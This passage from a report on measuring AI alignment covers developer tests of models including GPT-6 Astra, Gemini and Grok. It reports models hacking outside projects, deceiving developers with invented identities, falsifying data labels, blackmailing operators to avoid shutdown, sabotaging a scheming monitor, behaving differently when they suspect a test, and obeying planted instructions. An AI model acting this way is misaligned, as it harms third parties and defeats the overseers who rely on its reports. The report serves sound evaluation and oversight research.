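OpenAI checked this by excluding every task where it found signs of such awareness in either model's reasoning. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the gap should have shrunk if it did. The check cannot detect awareness that a model does not put into words.

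OpenAI also tested how realistic the simulations were. It gave Sol pairs of transcripts, one original and one simulated, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. This suggests that the simulations are hard to recognise, but Astra may be better than Sol at recognising them.

Two other limits matter more. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning generally reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's serious actions than of Sol's. The method also replays only the final turn of a task, which makes it poorly suited to finding problems that build up over many hours of a model's own decisions, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI describes the results as a signal about risk inside the company, where the tasks came from, not a direct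 measure of safety for customers.

### Improvement over a poor predecessor

A large improvement is easier to achieve when the previous model did badly. Suppose Sol's rate of serious misbehaviour in coding work was *k* times GPT-5.5's. Astra's rate was 34/73 of Sol's, or about 0.47, so relative to GPT-5.5 it was

0.47 × k

Astra misbehaves less often than GPT-5.5 only if Sol misbehaved less than about 2.15 times as often as GPT-5.5. If Sol misbehaved 1.5 times as often, Astra misbehaves about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. If Sol misbehaved three times as often, Astra misbehaves about 40% more often than GPT-5.5, even though its rate is about half of Sol's. OpenAI used different tasks to compare Sol with GPT-5.5 and Astra with Sol, so combining the results gives only a rough estimate. A direct comparison between Astra and GPT-5.5 would be better evidence that alignment had improved over more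 than one release.

The choice of tests can also make the predecessor look worse. OpenAI modelled the shortcut test on an incident that involved Sol, and it repeatedly revised the test of improper instructions from other agents to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic's replications of the Mythos 5 attack had the same problem. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It generated those prompts to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse.

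Comparisons with other models suggest that Astra did more than recover from Sol's worse score. On a benchmark OpenAI designed for safe computer use, Astra had the lowest misbehaviour rate of the five models tested, at 2.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was next at 9.5%, and Sol had the highest rate, at 22.0%.

The cheaper GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI added to the Astra card on 22 September, helps to separate alignment from capability. OpenAI found no clear improvement in its hacking ability over GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it never attacked the planted shortcut and received 36% fewer serious flags in a deployment simulation of 50,319 tasks. Changes in training are therefore a more likely cause of the improvement than greater hacking ability.

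GPT-6 Sol did not match Astra in every test. In the test with other agents, the model can find a message board containing instructions to do things such as disclose private information. GPT-6 Sol followed the instructions in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, and Astra never followed them. Astra's greater capability may have helped, but differences in training could also be responsible.

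### What zero failures can exclude

Astra's results include many zeros, and a zero is more informative when it comes from more trials. Suppose a model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is approximately

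p ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bounds it gives vary widely across Astra's card. The last two rows below come from tests of "dots", always-on agents that OpenAI built on Astra and launched on 29 September.

| Clean result | Trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No severity-4 flags in deployment simulation | 54,218 | 0.0055% |
| No misaligned actions after misleading notifications | 151 | 2.0% |
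| No failures when a user's permissions changed mid-task | 17 | 16% |

(For 17 trials the approximation is slightly too high, so the table uses the exact value.)

Finding no severity 4 actions rules out a rate above about one in 18,000 tasks. That is a strong result for a company running a few thousand similar tasks, but over a million tasks it would still allow up to 55 actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

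The bound also holds only if the monitor detects every such action. If it caught only half of them, the upper bound would double to 0.011%. Related tasks weaken the bound too, because ten requests about the same project provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to tasks like those in the sample. It limits the overall rate *r*, but anyone planning to give the model more access needs to know its propensity *p* when it has an opportunity. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the coding tasks (an invented number) gave Astra a realistic chance to pursue a broader plan. The simulation then included about 54 such chances, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on *p* of 3/54, or about 5.5%. If every task in a deployment offered that chance, the failure rate could be a thousand times the headline bound and still be consistent with the simulation. If none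 of the simulated tasks offered it, the simulation provides no bound on *p*.

OpenAI added a similar warning on 9 September, six days after the launch. The revised card says that observing no failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. It also says that the shortcut test involves only two planted services during unusually difficult hacking tasks, so the result of zero is limited evidence about anything else. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, described Astra as better aligned than Sol but did not mention evaluation awareness as a limitation. The revised card's overview mentions this limitation.

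### The outside tests

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra a test much like the shortcut test and got a different result. According to OpenAI, the institute simulated difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It based the test on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. Other AI models simulated all the tools, so Astra could not reach any real system.

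When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra went beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Its actions included writing malicious code for an outside project, inventing identities to deceive developers, and making legitimate contributions first to gain their trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went beyond the scope in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

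Both this test and OpenAI's involve a hard hacking task and a tempting target that is off limits. Astra had a perfect record in OpenAI's test but not in this one, which is evidence against reading "most aligned" broadly. The institute's results do not include a rate for Sol, so they don't show whether Astra also improved on Sol in this test.

The thirtyfold drop with clearer instructions suggests that Astra usually respects a boundary when someone states it. That helps developers who can anticipate what to forbid, but it is less reassuring about situations nobody has anticipated. In a subset of runs that were especially likely to lead to violations, Astra considered scope in its reasoning every time. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even in some cases where it recognised them as automated.

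Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the environment was simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger. Anthropic's replication tests have the same problem. The institute was still investigating whether this was the case when OpenAI reported the findings. In separate tests, the institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

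Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In one of its scenarios, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. Astra falsified no labels in another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would cause.

This is a very large improvement in a task unrelated to hacking. The number of runs also matters. If Apollo had run the main scenario only 100 times with Astra, as it did with Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

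Apollo concluded, however, that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the testing period was short and Astra was often aware of being tested. Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort listed, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum.

### Are the zeros a warning sign?

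Critics of the launch argued that OpenAI had fixed specific failures without changing the disposition behind them. They pointed out that Astra improved most in tests resembling the Hugging Face incident, where failure rates fell from over 50% to zero, and much less in ordinary work.

The pattern is real but less consistent than this suggests. The critics' estimate of a two- to threefold reduction in the workplace tests fits the results with the confirmation policy, but without the policy the reduction was more than fivefold. Some critics also described milder flags in coding work as about equally common in both models, but they were 30% less common in Astra. One critique gave Sol's falsification rate in Apollo's scenario as 0.36% instead of 36%, which made a roughly two-hundredfold improvement look twofold. With the correct figure, this is one of Astra's largest improvements, and it is unrelated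 to the incident.

Another objection is that a sudden drop to zero is itself suspicious. A model that took a planted shortcut would almost certainly be caught, so a model that had learned to misbehave only when it could get away with it would leave the shortcut alone. METR had raised this possibility after testing Sol.

OpenAI looked in Astra's reasoning for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. In the shortcut test, Astra often reasoned about how its work would be graded, but this reasoning was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also considered that the shortcut might be a trap, but attacked it anyway in most runs. Suspecting a trap was evidently not enough to make Sol behave well, so it may not explain why Astra did.

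Astra's remaining failures are also hard to reconcile with the idea that it hides misbehaviour whenever it might be tested. It worked around warnings in 19% of runs, used credentials without permission in simulated coding tasks, and attacked outside projects in the government tests while openly discussing whether they were in scope. A model that hid its misbehaviour more selectively could still produce these results, and a test in which the model expects to be caught cannot rule this out. But a simpler explanation for most of the evidence is that Astra really has improved at respecting clear boundaries and still overreaches when boundaries are vague.

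### The same model with more time

The dots agents offer a limited test of whether Astra still gets good results when it has more independence. Each has its own cloud computer and works across a user's email and other accounts for long periods. OpenAI repeated several alignment tests with simulated time limits ranging from four minutes to a year. With more time, the rate at which Astra worked around warnings fell slightly, from 17.2% to 15.0%. OpenAI cautions that Astra may simply have engaged less with its tasks under the one-year limit.

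Longer sequences of tasks had a clearer effect. In another test, the agent received a series of tasks in the same environment. What it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without announcement, so it had to infer the new limits from business records and other clues. It overstepped its authority in a moderately serious way in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve. OpenAI found no severe violations in either case.

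Some increase is inevitable, because a longer sequence gives Astra more chances to make a mistake. But if every task carried the same independent risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would raise the rate only to about 14%. The rest of the increase could be chance, or Astra may track its limits less reliably as earlier permissions accumulate. Either way, a failure rate measured in short sessions would understate how often the agent oversteps in long ones.

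## Google DeepMind, xAI and comparisons between developers

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly test how often their models misbehave. Google DeepMind initially focused on whether a model could deceive its overseers if it tried. xAI, which makes the Grok models, relied mainly on how often its models lied on a public benchmark. Google DeepMind and xAI have since changed what they report.

### The argument from inability

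The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's set of rules for handling severe risks from its models. In the February 2025 version, Google added an exploratory section on deceptive alignment, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate. The section focused on the level of capability at which this could become dangerous.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a paper from Google DeepMind, develops this into a full safety argument. It includes five tests of stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Eleven more test situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. The argument has three steps:

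1. To cause severe harm by scheming (covertly and deliberately pursuing a harmful goal), a model needs both abilities.
2. This model lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The researchers conclude that a model that fails the tests is "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. None of the models they tested had a concerning level of either ability.

In the formula r = q × p, the propensity *p* cannot exceed 1, so

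r ≤ q

A model that can carry out a harmful plan in only 0.1% of sessions will do so in at most 0.1% of them, even if it tries every time. The main merit of this argument is that it doesn't require measuring *p*, the model's propensity to try. That is useful because a model can spoil a propensity test by recognising it and behaving well, whereas recognising a test does not give a model abilities it lacks.

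A model could still fail an ability test on purpose. A weak model is unlikely to do this consistently without arousing suspicion, because that takes some of the same stealth and situational awareness that the tests measure. The risk grows as models approach the threshold. Testers can reduce it by training the model on similar tasks or giving it better tools, to bring out its full ability.

The argument provides no evidence about a model's values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models can each carry out a harmful plan in 0.1% of sessions. One would try at every opportunity and the other never would, but both pass. If later training raises the ability of both to 40% without changing their dispositions, the first will do harm in 40% of sessions and the second in none. The earlier results can't be used to tell them apart. Better tools could have the same effect without further training,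 because *q* also depends on affordances. Limited ability is also one step in Anthropic's risk argument, and that step will likewise stop holding once ability rises enough.

The argument also doesn't cover harm that involves no scheming, and a model can be reckless without hiding what it does. Claude Mythos 5, for example, broke into a real company's database while pursuing its assigned task, and it wrote out its reasoning as it went. The damage was far below what the paper means by severe harm.

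### Google's tests of conduct

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The April 2026 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists stealth and situational awareness as a "tracked capability level", so Google's safety case still includes tests of what its models can do.

Google DeepMind added a test of propensity the following month. *Gram* (2026) describes 17 simulated scenarios in which Gemini models work as agents and have an incentive to sabotage something. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. The researchers attribute many of these cases to "overeagerness", meaning that the model became too absorbed in a role or pursued a goal too hard.

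In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google DeepMind describes a scenario in which a model reviews a series of code changes. One change upgrades the system that detects scheming, and a misaligned model might invent an excuse to reverse the upgrade. In some runs, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as securing legal personhood for language models. Those runs help predict what a misaligned Gemini would do, but they are not evidence that Gemini has such goals.

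A reader commenting on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* points out that removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the instructions reduced sabotage, so part of the measured rate may come from the wording. Gemini 3.1 also produced more scheming-related reasoning than earlier versions, and the reader asks whether it was better at spotting opportunities, less well aligned or more inclined to play a role. Under all three explanations, the increase weakens any argument that the model is safe because it is unable to scheme, but it would mean that the model's values had got worse only if the model was less well aligned.

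Recognising a test did not always improve behaviour either. According to the same comment, a model sometimes concluded that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and that it ought to pass. A model can misbehave because it thinks the situation is artificial, as in the simulations of the Mythos 5 attack.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers both the model's capabilities and its behaviour, so the company no longer relies only on what its models cannot do. The chapter on loss of control assesses Argon against Google's capability levels, then considers the overall risk and the assumptions behind that judgement. A separate alignment assessment covers overreach, cheating and specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). Google also describes monitoring and prevention measures under the heading of AI control.

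Argon is no longer Google's strongest model. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a successor on 28 October and highlighted its cybersecurity skills and its ability to work on long tasks. Both could make a harmful plan easier to carry out, so a finding that Argon could not carry out such a plan would not automatically apply to Carbon.

### xAI's dishonesty rate

xAI measured deception with MASK, a public benchmark that puts a model under pressure to lie. MASK compares what the model asserts under pressure with what it says it believes when asked neutrally. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as the rate at which the model knowingly makes false statements on the benchmark's 1,000 questions. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that this rate rose from 43% for Grok 4 to 49% for the reasoning version of Grok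 4.1.

xAI's safety framework set a limit of 50%. The week after publishing it, the company announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%, as the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. xAI's defence was that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that people would use it for coding, not as a general assistant. The first part is an argument from inability. The second is hard to accept, since much of the serious misbehaviour that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported occurred when models were working as coding agents.

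xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, still had a section on loss of control. By August, the company was using the name SpaceXAI, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has no such section. A section called "Behaviors" reports two rates instead:

| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty under pressure to lie | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Giving up a correct answer to agree with the user | 0.01% | 0.04% |

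Grok's dishonesty rate fell from 49% to under 2%, but some or all of that fall may come from a change in grading. SpaceXAI now uses a modified test, MASK-Rectified, which does not count an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The change is reasonable, because a model asked to speak as a company's press officer may not be trying to deceive anyone. But if 96% of the answers previously counted as lies were role play, the new grading alone would account for the whole fall. Separating a change in honesty from the change in grading would require grading the same model both ways.

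Excluding role play also removes behavior that Google counts. In *Gram*, excessive role-playing was one reason Gemini models committed sabotage. Actions such as deleting a file have the same effect whether or not the agent is role-playing.

The card compares Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 on the same basis, and the more capable Grok 4.6 was dishonest nearly three times as often. If the modified test still has about 1,000 questions, Grok 4.5 gave roughly 7 dishonest answers and Grok 4.6 roughly 19, so both models were honest nearly all the time.

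A larger problem is that both tests measure only how a model answers questions. SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 can complete longer and harder tasks on its own than any of the company's previous models, and the capability tests include multi-hour programming work. But the "Behaviors" section contains no test in which the model has tools and meets a restriction it could get around. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes that an outside reader should be able to follow a developer's reasoning from measured behaviour to safety claim to remaining risk, but these two rates give no basis for a claim about how Grok behaves as an agent.

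SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports even less about alignment. Its safety section covers refusals, jailbreaks, hacking and biology, but includes no dishonesty rate or other alignment score. SpaceXAI built the model on a larger base model and trained it more heavily on tasks that take many hours. Grok 4.8 was still in beta testing in late November, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026).

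### Four numbers that do not compare

The four developers' main published figures count different things:

| Developer | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A mean grade on a scale up to 10 | Misaligned behaviour in staged sessions |
| Google | 2–3% | Runs with misbehaviour, in scenarios that encourage sabotage |
| OpenAI | 0.063% | Past coding tasks, re-run with GPT-6 Astra, that received a serious flag |
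| SpaceXAI | 1.90% | Dishonest answers under pressure to lie |

OpenAI's figure is about one-fortieth of Google's, but the same model could produce both. A model that misbehaves in 2.5% of tempting situations would score 2.5% on Google's test, where every scenario is tempting. It would score about 0.06% on OpenAI's if only one ordinary coding task in 40 were equally tempting.

Alignment is also hard to compare across developers because it means behaving as the developer intends, and developers intend different things. One developer may want a model to help with a security task that another wants it to refuse. A ranking across companies therefore has to apply one company's standard, or an outsider's, to every model.

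### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards to allow the tests.

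Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's for flattery, self-preservation, cooperation with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. It found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were overall at least as well aligned as its own. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, mainly because they were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model except o3 was prone to flattery to some degree. In scenarios with a clear opportunity and a strong motive, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their operators to avoid being shut down.

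The Claude models succeeded most often in a test of secret sabotage. Anthropic attributed this largely to their greater skill as agents, which would make the success rate more a measure of capability than of bad character.

In OpenAI's tests, the two Claude models were good at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to override them, but jailbreaks worked on them more often than on o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made more false statements. Which company's models were better on the accuracy tests depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

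Both companies said they were not aiming for an exact comparison, because each had different access to the other's models and knew its own far better. A developer knows which tool formats its model learned in training, how much reasoning effort a task needs and what instructions the model usually gets. A model given an unfamiliar tool can fail a task and so appear harmless, or misread a restriction and so appear reckless. Scenarios written to expose one company's past failures may also miss another's.

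The exchange was still more informative than either company's tests of its own models. Both companies' models were tested on the same scenarios, so differences in the scoring weights could not explain the gaps between them. Anthropic's finding about o3 is also more credible because it went against the company's interest. But the results dated quickly. By the time they appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1.

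### When developers rank their rivals

A developer's model often comes first in the developer's own tests. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest misbehaviour rate of five models on OpenAI's benchmark for safe computer use. On HackerBench, an internal SpaceXAI test that includes risky hacking requests, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests. The rate was 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 25.0% for GPT-5.5 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

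This does not require cheating, because a developer trains its models to avoid the failures it worries about most and writes tests for the same failures. SpaceXAI wrote HackerBench and uses it to measure how well its own safeguards work. SpaceXAI ran every model with its provider's standard safeguards, which is fairer than removing them, but the test still reflects SpaceXAI's view of which requests a model should refuse.

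Anthropic claimed in 2026 that Mythos 5 behaves better than other developers' models. Anthropic's audits support such a claim less well than they support a ranking of Claude models, because the company writes the scenarios and Claude models have judged the transcripts. If the judge shares a blind spot with the Claude model being tested, it would miss more of Claude's failures than of a rival model's that behaves differently.

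The settings used for rival models can affect a comparison as much as the choice of judge. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions could reduce one kind of attack by a factor of more than 100. Two equally well-behaved models could therefore get very different scores if Claude is tested in a familiar setup and a rival is tested without its normal instructions. A fair comparison would require testing each model in the setup its developer recommends and publishing the instructions, tools, safeguards and reasoning effort used.

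In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope far more often than the other models, which counts against a broad reading of Anthropic's claim. The exercise was only one challenge, but neither Anthropic nor a competitor designed it.

Researchers can also study failures across the industry without ranking developers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. The team includes people from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. One well-documented example can show that a model can fail in a particular way, so case studies depend much less on matching every setting than comparisons of failure rates do.

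## Studies that measure capability and alignment separately

More capable models might get better alignment scores simply because they are more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) checked for this effect in the safety benchmarks of the time. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They took the models' results on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most:

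capability of model *i* = Σ vⱼ Bᵢⱼ

Here *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s result on benchmark *j*, and *v*ⱼ is the weight of that benchmark. This single score captured 70.8% of the variation in the results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that more capable models always scored as safer, and −1 means that they always scored as less safe.

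| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loan approvals | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

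For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were therefore largely capability tests, and a developer could improve its results on them just by training a bigger model. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic. This was also true of base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, so chat training cannot be the only cause.

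Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of propensity may not. They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation for each benchmark. The 2024 results don't carry over directly to current alignment audits, because those audits mostly test conduct. None of the benchmarks in the 2024 study gave a model a real computer to work on.

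### Following the right instructions

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested ten command-line agents. They took 89 tasks from the capability benchmark Terminal-Bench and removed information from each instruction until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer solve the task from the instruction alone. They then put the missing information back as a cue, in a file or command output that an agent would normally come across while working. They placed a distractor next to the cue, a plausible instruction unrelated to the user's request.

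In one task, the user wants to recover missing records from a database. The agent needs a cue from a note, which states that the database's log is corrupted or encrypted and that there are 11 records in total. The note also contains a distractor, an instruction to save the operating-system kernel's version to a file. In the published example, all three agents used the cue. Opus 4.7 ignored the distractor because it had not come from the user, GPT-5.5 treated it as a further requirement, and Gemini 3.1 Pro carried it out first.

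The score has two parts. Cue use, *U*, is how often an agent solves a task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks that it can solve with the full instructions. Distraction resistance, *R*, is how often it leaves a distractor alone after seeing it. Task alignment is their product:

T = U × R

An agent that follows every instruction it finds gets an *R* of zero, and one that ignores them all gets a *U* of zero, so neither can score well.

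| Agent | Terminal-Bench tasks solved | Cue use | Distraction resistance | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are about equally capable, but Opus 4.7's alignment score is three times as high. Qwen-3.6 solves fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5.5 but has a better alignment score.

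Across the averages for all ten agents, the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved correlates at about 0.75 with cue use but only about 0.2 with distraction resistance. Without Opus 4.7, the correlation with distraction resistance falls to about −0.5. Ten agents are too few to tell whether capability helps or hurts resistance, but there is little sign that more capable agents resist distraction better.

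A test that measured only resistance could be misleading. One filter designed to block malicious instructions cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini carried out distractors from 65% to 3%, but it also removed the cues, so the model's task success fell from 36% to 1%.

The distractors in this benchmark are harmless, and some users would want an agent to follow notes it finds in their project. GPT-5.5's 23% is therefore evidence of poor judgement about whose instructions to follow, not of a willingness to do damage. The score also depends on the distractors' design. MiniMax M2.7 resisted 88% of generic distractors but only 50% of those tailored to the task. Opus 4.7's high score does not establish how it behaves elsewhere, since it attacked a real company in four of Anthropic's hacking test runs.

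### Working out what the user wants

In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) use "task alignment" in a different sense, to mean finding out what task a user has in mind. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of an agent that has to act without seeing everything that matters, in this case the user's real goal.

In the shopping version, a simulated user might say "I need something to keep him busy" when the goal is to buy a particular toy excavator. The assistant can ask questions, and the simulated user, played by another language model, gradually reveals more. The assistant decides when to stop asking and start the task. After each turn, the researchers have it rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation, so that the candidates don't give anything away in the main one. Its rank score is

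1 − (position of the true task − 1) / 14

This is 1 if the true task comes first and 0 if it comes last. A random order would average 0.5.

Shopping works as a control because all 14 models in the study can do the task. With full instructions, they score between 81% and 88%. With vague ones, Dai and colleagues report rank scores from 0.28 to 0.81, so the highest is nearly three times the lowest. The 0.81 may be an error, because the best model has the same score on another of the paper's measures, which subtracts points for long conversations. The formula for that measure implies a rank score of at most 0.74 if conversations last no more than 15 turns. The highest rank score would then still be up to 2.6 times the lowest, even though the models hardly differ in their ability to do the task.

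The other two settings, coding and professional work, include models with very different abilities. In these, the researchers divided the differences in rank score into a part that capability explains, a part that is consistent but unrelated to capability, and a remainder:

| | Coding | Professional work |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by capability | 50% | 43% |
| Consistent but unrelated to capability | 39% | 39% |
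| *p*-value for the unrelated part | 0.017 | 0.055 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result for coding is statistically significant and the one for professional work narrowly misses. The sample is also less varied than its 14 models suggest, because five are versions of Qwen3.5 and three are versions of GPT-5.4. Comparing all three settings gives better evidence that the part unrelated to capability is real. With the effect of capability removed, models that did well in one setting still tended to do well in the others (*p* = 0.017), and this held when any one model family was left out.

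"Unrelated to capability" here means only unrelated to the ability to do a task that someone has already specified. Drawing out what a person wants is also a skill, and a fraudster needs it too. In a small comparison with five products, people playing the assistant found the right one in 48% of sessions, compared with 37% for the best model. The models could work out the answer from a good conversation but were worse at conducting one. Their median success rose from about 25% to 49.5% when they read conversations that people had conducted.

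GPT-5.4 usually stopped asking questions after one or two turns, whatever the setting, so part of the problem may be habit. But the researchers ran every model with its reasoning switched off or at the lowest level, which may have made GPT-5.4 stop sooner. Reinforcement learning on the shopping task raised a small Qwen model's success rate from 15.2% to 23.6% and cut the share of cases in which it was confident and wrong from 53% to 19%. The study is good evidence that capability benchmarks cannot replace a test of whether a model understands its user. It doesn't show whether a model that understands its user will also respect a restriction the user wants enforced.

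### What one overall grade hides

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) covered a wider range of conduct, testing 24 models on 37 behaviours such as flattery, privacy protection and sabotage. Many of its 904 scenarios included several turns of escalating pressure or simulated tools. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each result from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest mean score, 4.66, just ahead of Opus 4.5 itself, and Mistral Large 3 had the lowest, 2.92.

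One grade could arguably summarise such results, because a model that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the rest. A single underlying factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation in the models' scores, and 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive. This pattern could mean that models have something like a general good character, or that developers who train against one kind of failure also train against the others.

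The general factor correlated at 0.72 with an independent index of capability. Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks correlated with one another about as strongly. Petrova and Burden conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variation in alignment, but they had capability figures for only 19 models, so the plausible range runs from about 16% to 78%. The developers with the most money may spend the most on both capability and alignment, in which case the two would rise together even if neither affected the other.

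A single grade also hides large differences within a model. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness, which covers jailbreaks and similar attacks. Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Scores for protecting privacy ranged from 1.22 to 5.00 across models. The general factor accounted for only about 1% of the variation in self-preservation, so a model's overall grade is almost no help in judging whether it might resist shutdown.

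Even the models' ranking depends on how one summarises the grades. Grok 4.1 ranks eighth by the share of scenarios in which it scored at least 4, but eleventh by its mean score.

The judge's scores are fairly reliable. In a sample of 50 scenarios, they correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters. The judge and the raters agreed much less about which specific failings had occurred, so the scores are more trustworthy than the judge's reasons for them.

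### Audit rank and capability at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes both kinds of measurement for its own models. Its capability index combines many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is fixed at 130. The September 2026 card gives values for three recent models, which the company also compared in the same automated audit:

| Model | Released | Capability index | 95% interval | Audit rank among the three |
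|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 159.5 | 156.3–165.5 | 3 |
| Opus 5 | July | 160.7 | 157.4–167.1 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | 2 |

The least capable of the three models has the worst audit result, and the second most capable has the best. This is weak evidence of any relationship, because half of the six possible orders would match the capability ranking at least as well.

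The capability ranking is uncertain too, since each model's value lies inside the intervals of the other two. Anthropic's July card described Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5, while the September index puts Opus 5 slightly ahead. The order changes again in Anthropic's test of diagnosing faults that its engineers had already solved, where Opus 5 did best, followed by Mythos 5.1 and then Mythos 5. That order matches the audit, although Anthropic suspects that Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5.1 is partly a quirk of the test.

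The table supports a more modest point, similar to the one from the shopping control. The three models are within 2.5 points of each other in capability, but Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the other two in simulated hacking exercises, so something other than general capability must account for most of that difference. A model's rank can also differ between the audit and other tests. Sonnet 5 ranked low in the audit but did the least severe harm in one of the hacking exercises.

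Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Mythos 5.2 the world's most powerful model. Their scores can't just be added as a fourth row, because Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and has also been changing the audit's scenarios. A fair comparison would need new figures for the older models.

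### How capability affects a score

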